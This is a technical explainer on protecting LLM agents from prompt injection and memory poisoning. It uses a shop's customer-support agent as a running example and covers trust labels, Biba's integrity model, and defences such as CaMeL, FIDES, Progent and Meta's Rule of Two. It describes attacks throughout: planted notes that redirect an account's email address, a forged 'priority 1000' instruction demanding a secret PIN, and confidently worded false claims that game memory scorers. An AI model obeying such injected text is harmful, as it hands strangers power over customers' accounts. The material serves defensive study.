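A gate that treats a logged-in customer differently from a stranger needs a record of which of them made a request, and it can't rely on the model for that. Dash and colleagues point out that a model can't reliably work out where each passage came from once text from several sources is in the same prompt. They add that current agents have no robust way to track the origin of what they store. The software around the model can record the source of each email, web page and note because it fetches them and puts them into the prompt.

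A text's provenance is a record of where it came from and which earlier texts went into it. The software can use this record to give each piece of text a trust level, which it stores beside the text and passes on to anything the agent derives from it.

### Assigning a level by source

The shop could use three levels, with higher numbers for text that fewer outsiders could have influenced.

| Level | Source |
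|---|---|
| 3 | The developers' instructions, employees' requests, and facts that the shop's own systems produce, such as the price of an order |
| 2 | Messages from a customer who has logged in |
| 1 | Emails, web pages and anything else from a person whose identity nobody has checked |

A message's trust level should depend on how it arrived, not on its content. A stranger can sign an email with a customer's name, but can't open a login session without the customer's password.

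One database record can contain text from several sources. In the ForcedLeak attack, a stranger typed hostile instructions into a web form, which put them in Salesforce's own customer records. If everything in the company's database had been given a single high trust level, those instructions would have had it too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that can attach a label to each field of a tool's result. The price of a kettle could then have level 3 and the customer's delivery instructions level 2.

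Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who could have written a text, instead of giving it a number. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D another, a text that combines them has the label {A, B, C, D}. Such a list is more informative than a rank but can become long, and three levels are enough to follow what happens at the shop.

A trust level narrows down who could have put a falsehood in a piece of text. It doesn't measure whether the text is true, because a stranger's email may be accurate and an employee may be mistaken.

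### The level of a derived text

Agents constantly turn old text into new text, for example by summarising an email. The basic rule is that a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

t(result) = min t(inputs)

If the model writes a summary from the shop's instructions at level 3 and an email at level 1, the summary gets level 1. Some designs number their levels the other way round and take the maximum, which has the same effect.

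The rule comes from K. J. Biba's integrity model, set out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security had concentrated on who could read secret information, and Biba asked who should be able to change information. His example was a database of transport routes. Many programs may read it, but very few should be able to alter it, because military logistics depend on its being correct in a national emergency.

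In Biba's "low-water mark" policy, every program and file has an integrity level. When a program s reads a file o, the program's level becomes

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

and from then on it may change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that information then cannot pass from one file to a file with a higher level, however many programs it goes through. Each program drops at least to the level of what it reads and cannot write above that, so the level can't rise at any step.

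Biba also considered two alternatives to the low-water mark policy. Under the "strict integrity" policy, a program may not read anything below its own level, which would stop a support agent from reading its email. Under the "ring" policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but must check that what it reads is sound. A language model is badly suited to checking this, so the low-water mark is the most natural of the three policies for an agent.

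An engineer can often trace which inputs to an ordinary program affected which outputs, but anything in a language model's prompt may affect anything in its reply. Costa and colleagues therefore treat the entire prompt, including the tool definitions, as input and give the reply the lowest trust level found anywhere in the prompt.

### One email, a month later

In March a stranger emails the shop to say that a customer, Ms Berg, has a new email address. The software handles the email like this:

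1. It gives the email level 1, because nobody has checked who sent it.
2. The model summarises the email as "Ms Berg's address has changed", followed by the new address. The prompt contained the shop's instructions and the email, so the summary gets min(3, 1) = 1.
3. The software stores the summary as a note, together with its level, the date and a reference to the original email. The model has no part in choosing the level.
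4. In April an employee asks the agent to check Ms Berg's contact details and send her a reset link. The software retrieves the note and puts it into the prompt, still at level 1.
5. The model proposes changing the address on the account. The prompt contained the instructions, the employee's request and the note, so the proposal gets min(3, 3, 1) = 1.

The gate now knows that text from an unidentified sender may have influenced the proposal, and it can find the email responsible.

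Suppose that at step 3 the software had instead labelled the note as the agent's own knowledge, because the agent wrote it. The shop might well give its own agent's notes level 3. In April the calculation would be min(3, 3, 3) = 3, and the proposal would look as if only the shop's developers and staff had contributed to it. The stranger's claim would have risen two levels without anyone checking it.

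Security researchers call this laundering. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, point out that a digital signature doesn't prevent it, because a signature proves who wrote an entry but not what the writer had read. Their design stores each memory with its writer, its trust level and a list of its "parents", the entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. In three scripted attacks, signatures alone stopped only the one in which an outsider without a registered key wrote the entry. They failed in the two in which the agent itself signed the hostile entry, but recording the parents as well stopped all three attacks.

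They also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo with a deliberately vulnerable setup. The attacks succeeded in all six with signatures alone and in none with the full design. The tests were small, and the three scripted attacks involved no live model. They show that the bookkeeping works as intended, but give little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Trust inferred from content

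Tracking where each memory came from takes work at every step, so some researchers have tried to judge memories by their content instead. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a defence for an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attacker tried to plant notes saying that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, which would make the agent return the wrong person's records.

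The defence gave each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combined checks of whether the agent's code was safe, whether it was relevant to the question, whether the answer was right, and whether the text matched known patterns of poisoning. The defence stored only memories with high scores. Each score then decayed over time, and the software stopped retrieving a memory once its score fell below a threshold.

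The researchers ran 101 poisoned queries against two models, each of which served as both the agent and the judge of its own output. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate memories reached the scoring stage. All scored 0.4 or less, and the defence rejected every one, including harmless ones, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of the accepted candidates, 54 were poisoned.

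Even with time decay, the filter removed none of the 82 entries in the second run when the researchers simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5. A more basic weakness of decay is that it lowers the scores of genuine memories as they age, while an attacker can always send a new false one.

Both models are old, and a newer judge might score these entries better. But the defence also had an advantage that a working agent wouldn't have: it could compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that their defence acted as a "confidence filter" rather than a security filter.

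Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured how easily an attacker can produce that confidence. His memory system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. It updates these probabilities according to how reliable each new claim seems. Hedges such as "I think" lower the reliability, and words such as "confirmed" raise it. Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, along the lines of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified". These claims received an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged wording. He notes that this shows how to game his own scorer but doesn't prove that any particular product would fail. Still, any score based on wording has the same problem, because the attacker chooses the wording.

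His remedy is to cap the score by provenance:

reliability = min(provenance, content)

If a web page has a provenance score of 0.2 and a claim on it scores 0.96 for confident wording, the claim gets min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2. Wording can lower a claim's score, as when a good source expresses doubt, but can't raise it above the source's provenance score.

In a simulation, Singh tested up to 50 false claims from a source scored at 0.2 against four trusted claims. One false claim was enough to overturn the trusted ones in a memory that kept the latest claim, and in one that scored claims by content. In a memory that kept the majority claim, three false claims failed but ten succeeded. No attack succeeded with the cap in place.

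Repeating a false claim didn't help the attacker because the source had a low reliability score. If a fact has two possible values, a claim with reliability r multiplies the odds of the claimed value by r / (1 − r). That factor is 24 at r = 0.96 but one quarter at r = 0.2, so each repetition from a source scored at 0.2 makes the false value less likely. Repetition helps the attacker when r is above one half, and the defence did fail once the source's score rose above about 0.55.

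The cap also discounts honest corrections that come from a source with a low trust score. When Singh sent true corrections through a source scored at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. If Ms Berg really had changed her address and told the shop by email, the shop's agent would be slow to accept the new address.

The cap also fails when false claims are laundered through a tool the agent trusts. When the claims took on the tool's high score, every attack succeeded again. Success returned to zero only when the claims kept their original source's low score. Singh assumed this tracking in the simulation without building it, and assigned the sources' scores by hand. The capped score therefore still requires provenance records like those of Ouyang and Hou.

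### Software labels and trained rankings

Models also learn to rank text by its source. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by priority (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). A prompt injection violates this hierarchy if it makes the model go against an instruction from a higher-priority source.

Like the role markers, this ranking works only as far as the model has been trained to respect it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that providers deliberately train models to follow the ranking, and that ordinary training conversations reinforce it because the model in them almost always obeys the system message.

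This kind of training is still developing. *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a dataset for improving the instruction hierarchy in frontier models. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the usual handful of roles with numbered privilege levels written into the prompt. It tests whether thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, follow the higher-privilege instruction when two conflict.

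An attacker can forge a trust ranking that is written inside the prompt. *IH-Challenge* reproduces an attack in which the attacker presents text as a system instruction with "priority 1000" and demands that the model reveal a secret PIN. A well-trained model may ignore this, but it has to detect that the rank is false. Software that keeps trust levels in a separate record never reads them from the text, so a stranger's email stays at level 1 even if it begins with "trust level 3".

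The two methods can work together. Training makes the model less likely to propose a harmful action, and if the model proposes one anyway, the software's label determines how strictly the gate checks it. *MemLineage* prints a trust label around each memory in the prompt so the model can take it into account. The gate reads the same labels directly and doesn't rely on the model to report which memories it used.

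Training a model to respect trust labels can also be counterproductive if a label is wrong. *When Context Gets Root* warns that a model gives text more influence once the software marks it as privileged. In Unit 42's demonstration, Bedrock Agents marked the poisoned summary as privileged by placing it among the system instructions.

### How one untrusted text lowers everything

The minimum rule is safe, but it can leave an agent with almost nothing it trusts. One stranger's email lowers the whole prompt to level 1, along with everything the model writes afterwards, even text that the email did not affect. Biba described the same problem in 1977, writing that the low-water mark had "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program could lose the ability to do its job by reading the wrong file. It could recover only by starting over.

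An agent can start again with a fresh prompt, but the problem returns when it retrieves notes from its memory. Suppose 10% of the shop's notes are at level 1 and the software retrieves five notes at random for each task. The chance that at least one is at level 1 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so if the agent writes a new note after each task, 41% of the new notes will be at level 1. If the agent then wrote another generation of notes from those, 93% would be at level 1. Real retrieval isn't random, but the share of level 1 notes still rises, and a label that applies to nearly every note is of little use to the gate.

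One response is to count only the inputs that influenced the result. *MemLineage* can have a second model score how strongly each parent affected a new note, from 0 to 1, and ignore parents at or below a threshold. This keeps more notes at a high trust level, but a chain of summaries can lose its link to an untrusted source. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the scores for five successive summaries were 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, each 30% lower than the last. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary has no parent that counts, so the design labels it as trusted. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.1 or lower for chains of that length.

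That default is the opposite of the fail-safe rule that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. An attacker can get a trusted label by manipulating the scoring model into giving every parent a low score. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk and say that a developer can reverse the default but will get more false alarms.

Costa and colleagues describe a more careful method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It estimates which messages influenced the model's reply, then has the model write the reply again with only those messages in the prompt. The label then describes the text that was in the prompt when the model produced the final version.

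The more thorough remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the main prompt from the start, as the dual-model pattern does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this pattern in terms of labels, as a way to keep untrusted data from lowering the trust level of the planner's prompt.

FIDES applies the idea selectively, by comparing the label of each part of a tool's result with the prompt's current label. It shows the planning model any part that wouldn't lower the prompt's level, and hides the rest in variables that keep their own labels. If the shop's agent looks up an order, the model could see the price and the date, while the customer's delivery instructions stay in a variable. An action can then have a different level from its arguments. For example, the decision to pass a case to a person might be at level 3, while the customer's account of the problem,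 sent as an argument, is at level 1.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using software to block actions that broke the trust rules. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules. With o1, an early reasoning model, it completed 16% more. When the rules were switched off, FIDES performed 6.3% worse than the ordinary agent. FIDES stopped every injection in the benchmark with suitable rules in force, but without them it was vulnerable like the other designs, because a label has no effect unless software acts on it.

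Separate contexts can't help with tasks whose steps come from the text itself, such as Costa and colleagues' example of completing the items in a to-do app. Once the model reads the list, the prompt takes on the list's trust level. Such tasks need a legitimate way to raise a trust level.

### Raising a level by endorsement

Deliberately raising a text's trust level is called endorsement. It has to be done by a person or by a strict check in ordinary software, because the agent's own model can't do it. If the model reads the note about Ms Berg and classifies it as sound, that output is derived from the note, so it also has level 1. Letting the output raise the note's level would again base trust on content.

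At the shop, that person could be Ms Berg, confirming the new address from her old mailbox. If she does, the software stores the address as a separate entry, with her confirmation as its source, and leaves the stranger's note at level 1. It should endorse only the address, since the note might contain other claims that she never saw. An employee could approve the change instead, but only after speaking to her, because a note can look plausible and still be false.

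A strict check can compare a claim with a record that the attacker can't alter. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest this for their hospital agent, which could check a protected database to see whether one patient's data had moved to another number. The shop could check an order number this way, but it couldn't confirm a new address that isn't in its database.

Software can also limit how much untrusted text gets through. FIDES does this by making a quarantined model reply in a fixed format, which becomes part of the label. A yes-or-no answer ranks as safest, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. For some purposes, the shop's rules might allow a yes-or-no answer from a stranger's email but not a sentence from it.

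The ranking reflects how much information an answer can carry. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no and about 2.6 bits for six categories of email. But twenty yes-or-no answers together have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, which is enough to encode any four-letter word, so the software should limit how many answers it accepts from one source.

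An attacker can benefit from controlling even a yes-or-no answer. If the shop asks the quarantined model whether an email really comes from Ms Berg, the attacker only needs it to answer yes. Fixed-format answers are therefore a reasonable basis for sorting emails into queues, but a poor one for deciding who owns an account.

People and checks will sometimes endorse a false claim, so the software should also record who or what endorsed it, when and on what grounds. If the shop later learns that somebody deceived its employee, it can lower the endorsed entry's trust level. It can then follow the lists of parents to every note the agent derived from that entry and lower those too. Without these lists, the shop could delete the original but could not reliably find the copies, which often kept an attack going in the MemoryDojo tests.

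## Making permissions depend on trust

Once the software has recorded that a stranger's email lies behind a proposed action, the gate needs a rule for what to do about it. A trust policy provides one. For each action, the developers choose the lowest trust level they will accept, and the gate permits action a in context c only if

t(c) ≥ r(a)

Here t(c) is the level of the least trusted text in the prompt that produced the proposal, and r(a) is the level the action requires.

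### Required levels for the shop's six actions

The shop gives level 3 to its developers, its employees and its own records, level 2 to customers who have logged in, and level 1 to everyone else. Its developers might set these requirements:

| Action | Required level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the case to a person | 1 | An employee reads the case before anything changes |
| Send a password-reset link | 1 | Customers who need one can't log in, and the link goes only to the address on file |
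| Show an order | 2 | Orders contain names, addresses and purchases |
| Open a return | 2 | Strangers shouldn't be able to arrange returns for other people |
| Change the email address | 2 | Whoever controls the address can reset the password |
| Refund the original card | 3 | The customer gains from a refund, so an employee has to request it |

When the employee asks the agent to check Ms Berg's contact details and send her a reset link, the stranger's note lowers the prompt's trust level to 1. Changing the address requires level 2, so the gate blocks the change, even though the note has led the model to choose it. Sending the link requires only level 1, so the gate allows it, and the link goes to Ms Berg's real address.

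If Ms Berg logs in and asks for the change herself, the prompt contains the shop's instructions, her message and her account record. The prompt's level is min(3, 2, 3) = 2, and the gate permits the change. But if the software also retrieves the stranger's note, the level drops to 1 and the gate blocks her genuine request. The software would have to run her request again in a fresh prompt without the note.

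The policy also inconveniences honest customers. Someone who emails about a broken kettle now has to log in before the agent can open a return. Low trust levels also spread from one text to the next. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this problem "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Another customer could log in to his own account and ask the agent to change Ms Berg's email address. His message would have level 2, so the rule in the table would permit the change. A trust level records how well the shop has identified a sender, but not which accounts the sender may change. The gate therefore also has to check that the account being changed belongs to the person who logged in.

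Without that check, the agent is a confused deputy, a term from Hardy (1988). Suppose a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, but its users don't. A user can overwrite the file by naming it as the destination for the compiler's output, because the compiler uses its own permission to carry out the user's request.

The shop's agent can change every customer's account. If it uses its own permissions to follow instructions in a stranger's email, it gives the stranger, who could otherwise change none of those accounts, power over all of them. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that a personal assistant has the same weakness, because it follows injected instructions with the user's privileges and the user never sees the attack. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access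 to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

A safe general rule is to permit an action only if everyone whose text could have influenced the agent's proposal is entitled to take that action. A simple version uses the lowest trust level among those people. The rule can be inconvenient, because an employee who wants to refund a customer has to make the request in a prompt that doesn't include the customer's message.

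### CaMeL's checks on individual values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with a policy check on every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program.
2. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores them as variables with tags called capabilities.
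3. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function that examines the tags and permits or refuses the call.

The shop could use this to check $ADDRESS, the hidden variable for a customer's new email address. If the tag shows that the address came from an unidentified sender's email, the policy blocks the change to the account because the address is untrusted, even if the decision to change it was trustworthy.

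*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, which is hard to reconcile with the heavy losses that *AgentSys* measured. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and also reported that usefulness collapsed when the policies were on, although they blocked every attack. The loss of usefulness probably depends heavily on the model and the policies, so a developer may not reach 77%.

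Many injections succeeded in the reruns with the policies off, and two of them bypassed the separation between the models. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could turn each instruction into a tool call. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions, although the privileged model never read the file.

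Agents that work together need more than separate protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL reduced attack success to nearly zero, and a version covering the whole group eliminated it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and doesn't show that the model is immune to stronger ones.

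### FIDES and the question of who may read the data

FIDES also labels values, but its planner has more freedom. A CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, while the FIDES planner may open a hidden variable and use its contents to decide what to do next. Opening the variable lowers the prompt's trust level, which restricts the actions available afterwards.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits an action with serious consequences only if trusted text led to it. Developers can apply this rule separately to the decision to call a tool and to each argument in the call. For a tool that sends messages, they might require that the decision to send and the recipient come from trusted text, but allow the message body to draw on a web search.

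The second policy protects confidential data. Each piece of data has a list of permitted readers, and the permitted readers of a text that combines several pieces are the people on all of their lists. The gate permits a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader (R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers). For example, only Ms Berg and the shop's staff may read her order. If a stranger asks the shop about it, the gate blocks any email that would send them the details, whatever the model has written.

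The confidentiality policy limits what an attacker can learn, but an injection can still influence the agent. The agent's choices can also leak some information. If an agent calls one tool for customers with unpaid bills and another for everyone else, anyone who can see which tool it calls can learn whether a customer has unpaid bills.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, using GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary agent, first unprotected and then under the same policies.

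| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

*Share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from Costa and colleagues, rounded.*

Much of this large drop is deliberate. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the trust level, and the policy then blocks the payment. The researchers also attribute some failures to mistakes by GPT-4o, such as confusing variable names. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

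Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after inspection. They excluded such cases when, for example, the policy had blocked the attempt or had allowed only a harmless message.

The researchers also knew in advance where the attacks would come from, which a working developer wouldn't. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The result is strong evidence that the gate enforces its labels, but it doesn't show that developers will label the right fields.

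### Progent's control over new permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and refuses any call that no rule permits, instead of recording where each value came from. A language model adapts the list to the user's task. Trust matters when the list changes, because changes prompted by text the agent reads during the task can take effect automatically if they remove permissions, but need approval if they add them.

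In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy permits only a search for that email, because a model wrote it from the user's request alone.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. The model proposes permitting the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This adds permissions, so it needs approval.
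3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name, and Progent applies the change at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, Progent again requires approval.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks each policy change for a call that the new policy would permit and the old one would not. The new policy takes effect automatically only if no such call exists. The solver examines the rules, so hostile text can't make it classify an expansion as a restriction.

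On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent reduced it from 70.3% to 3.9%. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, when there was no attack, task success on AgentDojo fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%, and under attack it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. Progent's default refusal message gives the reason the call failed and repeats the user's request, which may help the agent return to its task.

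But Shi, He and colleagues got these figures with Progent set to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The low attack rate therefore came from the rules that the language model wrote, and the figures don't measure the guarantee. When the first policy was kept unchanged, the attack rate was 2.5%. When a person with strong security awareness reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

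Attacks designed for Progent, such as text telling the model to permit all tools, also raised the attack success rate only slightly in tests. An attacker might do better with a hostile email that persuades the model to remove a permission the task needs. Progent would apply that change automatically, and the agent could not finish the task.

### One rule for a whole session

Tracking every value requires substantial changes to an agent. McKerchar reported in May 2026 that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. A simpler policy is based on what an agent can do during a whole session.

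Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Under a rule that builds on this idea, an agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

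An agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to private data. It then gives up the ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. An injection from a web page may still be in its prompt, but the agent can no longer send anything to the attacker.

The shop's agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, has access to customers' accounts and can change them. Meta's rule would require supervision for the session, while the trust policy would still let the agent send a reset link on its own. Meta's rule is coarser, but it is easier to apply correctly, and a developer can use it before building any system of labels.

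Its simplicity has also attracted criticism. Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but objects that human confirmation shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". A copy of Meta's diagram that Conffab posted as *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe". In its text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and says that an agent which follows it can still give false answers or send spam.

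Long-term memory also creates a problem, because the rule applies within a session. If the agent reads no outside text in a session but the software retrieves a poisoned note, the session appears to have only two of the properties. Developers therefore have to treat stored notes as untrustworthy inputs unless they know where the notes came from.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual actions. Its software lets an agent read any file but blocks an email if both untrusted and sensitive data have influenced it. None of the attacks succeeded in five trials, but such a small test shows only that the rule works as written.

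### When permission is missing

The gate can end the task, let the agent continue with the actions it still has, or ask a person. Ending the task is safest when the agent was about to do something that no legitimate request would require. But if the gate always ends the task, anyone who can get an injection into the prompt can stop the agent's work. Wang and colleagues found that some defences that check actions refused so early that agents became unusable for complex tasks.

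Continuing with fewer actions is often better. When a stranger's email lowers the shop's prompt to level 1, the agent can still send a reset link or pass the case to an employee. The agent can also do the more sensitive steps first. If an employee asks for a refund and a summary of today's emails, the agent should request the refund before it reads the emails.

Prudentia, the agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, plans in this way. It builds on FIDES, but tells the model which labels and policies apply. Before it opens a variable containing untrusted text, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the text and list the actions it intends to take afterwards. This explanation helps the agent avoid losing permissions it will need. It isn't a safeguard, because the software enforces the policies whatever the model writes.

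An agent can also waste time after a refusal. In most of the unsuccessful runs, agents repeatedly attempted actions that the policy didn't permit. The gate should therefore pass a case to a person after several refusals, which would also alert the shop to a possible attack.

### How often people approve dangerous actions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that 15 ask people to approve actions while the agent is working. In 16, users can set in advance what the agent may do. Those permissions tend only to grow, and just two systems have any support for reducing them.

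Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how carefully people review such requests. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

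In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they do refuse when they are paying attention, or at least when they have a preference.

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, which now uses a classifier to review actions by default. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But people would have to be several times more careful in real work to catch even half of the dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but it is also a model and missed the rest.

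Asking for approval less often should help, and a trust policy makes this possible because the gate requires approval only for actions the policy doesn't already permit. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures the benefit by the total number of approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes, and by TCR@k, the share of all tasks it completes with at most k approvals each.

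Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes six without approval, two with one approval each and one with four approvals, and it fails the last. Its TCR@0 is 60%, its TCR@1 is 80%, and it completes 90% with unlimited approvals. It needs six approvals in total (2 × 1 + 4).

FIDES also looks better by these measures than it did in earlier tests, which gave the protected agent no approvals but let the unprotected one act as if a person had approved its every action. On AgentDojo, basic trust checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. On WASP, where no task requires the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, Prudentia needed no approvals.

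Part of the saving comes from asking people to endorse a text instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the person then has to notice any harmful item among the ten, and if they miss it, the gate treats the whole email as trusted. The researchers counted approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve, so they didn't measure how often people endorse a hostile email.

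*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) suggests asking the user for approval only when an action would commit them to something. A routine action that the user clearly requested needs one tap, while a riskier one triggers a prominent warning. The software has to determine the exact action before it asks, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's description of it. At the shop, a useful request would show the old and new email addresses and state that the new one came from an unidentified sender.

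The approval also has to come from a person, not the agent. McKerchar recommends tying it cryptographically to one action, because an agent could simulate or reuse an ordinary click on "OK". An employee at the shop might, for example, approve the change with a fingerprint on a separate device. That would prove who approved it, but not that the employee had checked the story.

### What a correctly enforced policy can still permit

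A gate enforces whatever policy the developers give it, even a flawed one. Suppose customers who have lost their passwords can't log in to update their addresses, so the shop's developers lower the trust level required for that action from 2 to 1. A stranger can now change the address on an account and have a reset link sent there, which is the original account takeover. Sending a reset link at level 1 was reasonable only because a stranger couldn't change where it went, so developers have to consider the actions together when they set trust levels.

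Having a language model write the policy saves work but introduces other mistakes. Most of Progent's failures on ASB occurred when a malicious tool closely resembled a genuine one in name and description and seemed relevant to the task. Shi, He and colleagues doubt that a person could have spotted these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust. Handwritten rules that specified which tools to trust stopped every attack.

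A policy can also permit a poorly made decision. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels, but not the descriptions, which were hidden in variables. It judged a large payment suspicious without reading its description and changed the password. The gate permitted the change because no untrusted text had reached the model.

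Like the designs that plan first, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent trust the user's request. A thief who logs in with Ms Berg's stolen password has level 2 and can change her email address, so the shop should require confirmation from her old mailbox. A real customer can also lie about a broken kettle, so the table requires an employee to request the refund, but the employee may believe the lie.

False text can also do harm through an action the user requested, such as paying an invoice with a false account number. CaMeL's evaluation recorded a payment directed by a document as one of its two successful injections, but its threat model excludes the case. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the same kinds of cases remained in four independent systems, and interprets them as a limit of defences that track information flow. A policy could refuse account numbers from untrusted documents, but the agent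 could then pay only people whose details the user had already confirmed.

At the shop, the least restricted action can lead to the most restricted ones. Anyone, including a stranger, can have a case and their story passed to an employee. If the employee believes the story and tells the agent to change the address, the request has level 3 and the gate permits it. The software should therefore show the employee the story's trust level and original source.

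## How much protection the layers give together

The shop's gate now makes four checks. It permits an action a with arguments x in context c only if

a ∈ A and V(a, x) and not B(a, x) and t(c) ≥ r(a)

A is the list of six actions. V(a, x) means the arguments are valid. B(a, x) means a blocklist rule matches, such as the rule against sending a reset link within seven days of an address change. As before, t(c) is the prompt's trust level and r(a) is the level the action requires.

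An action runs only if every check allows it, so adding a check never lets through an action that the others would have stopped. Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining several safeguards so that the failure of one doesn't by itself cause harm. It works only if the later safeguards stop the attacks that get past the earlier ones.

### The planted note and the four checks

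The attacker's email and the planted note both have trust level 1. When the model proposes changing the address on the account, the gate finds the action on the list. The new address has the right form. Nobody has logged in, so the gate has no session to compare the account with. No blocklist rule forbids address changes, but the action requires level 2, so the trust check refuses it. If the model then proposes a reset link, the gate permits it and the link goes to the real customer.

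Removing one layer at a time reveals what each contributes:

| Layer removed | What happens to the planted note | An attack that now gets further |
|---|---|---|
| Action list | The model may write a database command that changes the address | Any harmful command |
| Argument check | The trust check still refuses the address change | A logged-in customer changes the address on somebody else's account |
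| Blocklist | The trust check still refuses the address change | A deceived employee asks for an address change and then a reset link |
| Trust policy | The address changes, but the blocklist stops the reset link for seven days | A stranger changes an address by email |

Losing the action list does the most damage because the other checks depend on it. The developers set a required level for each of six actions, and their blocklist rule relies on one function that changes addresses. A database command has no required level. The gate could refuse any action without one, but that would reintroduce an allowlist.

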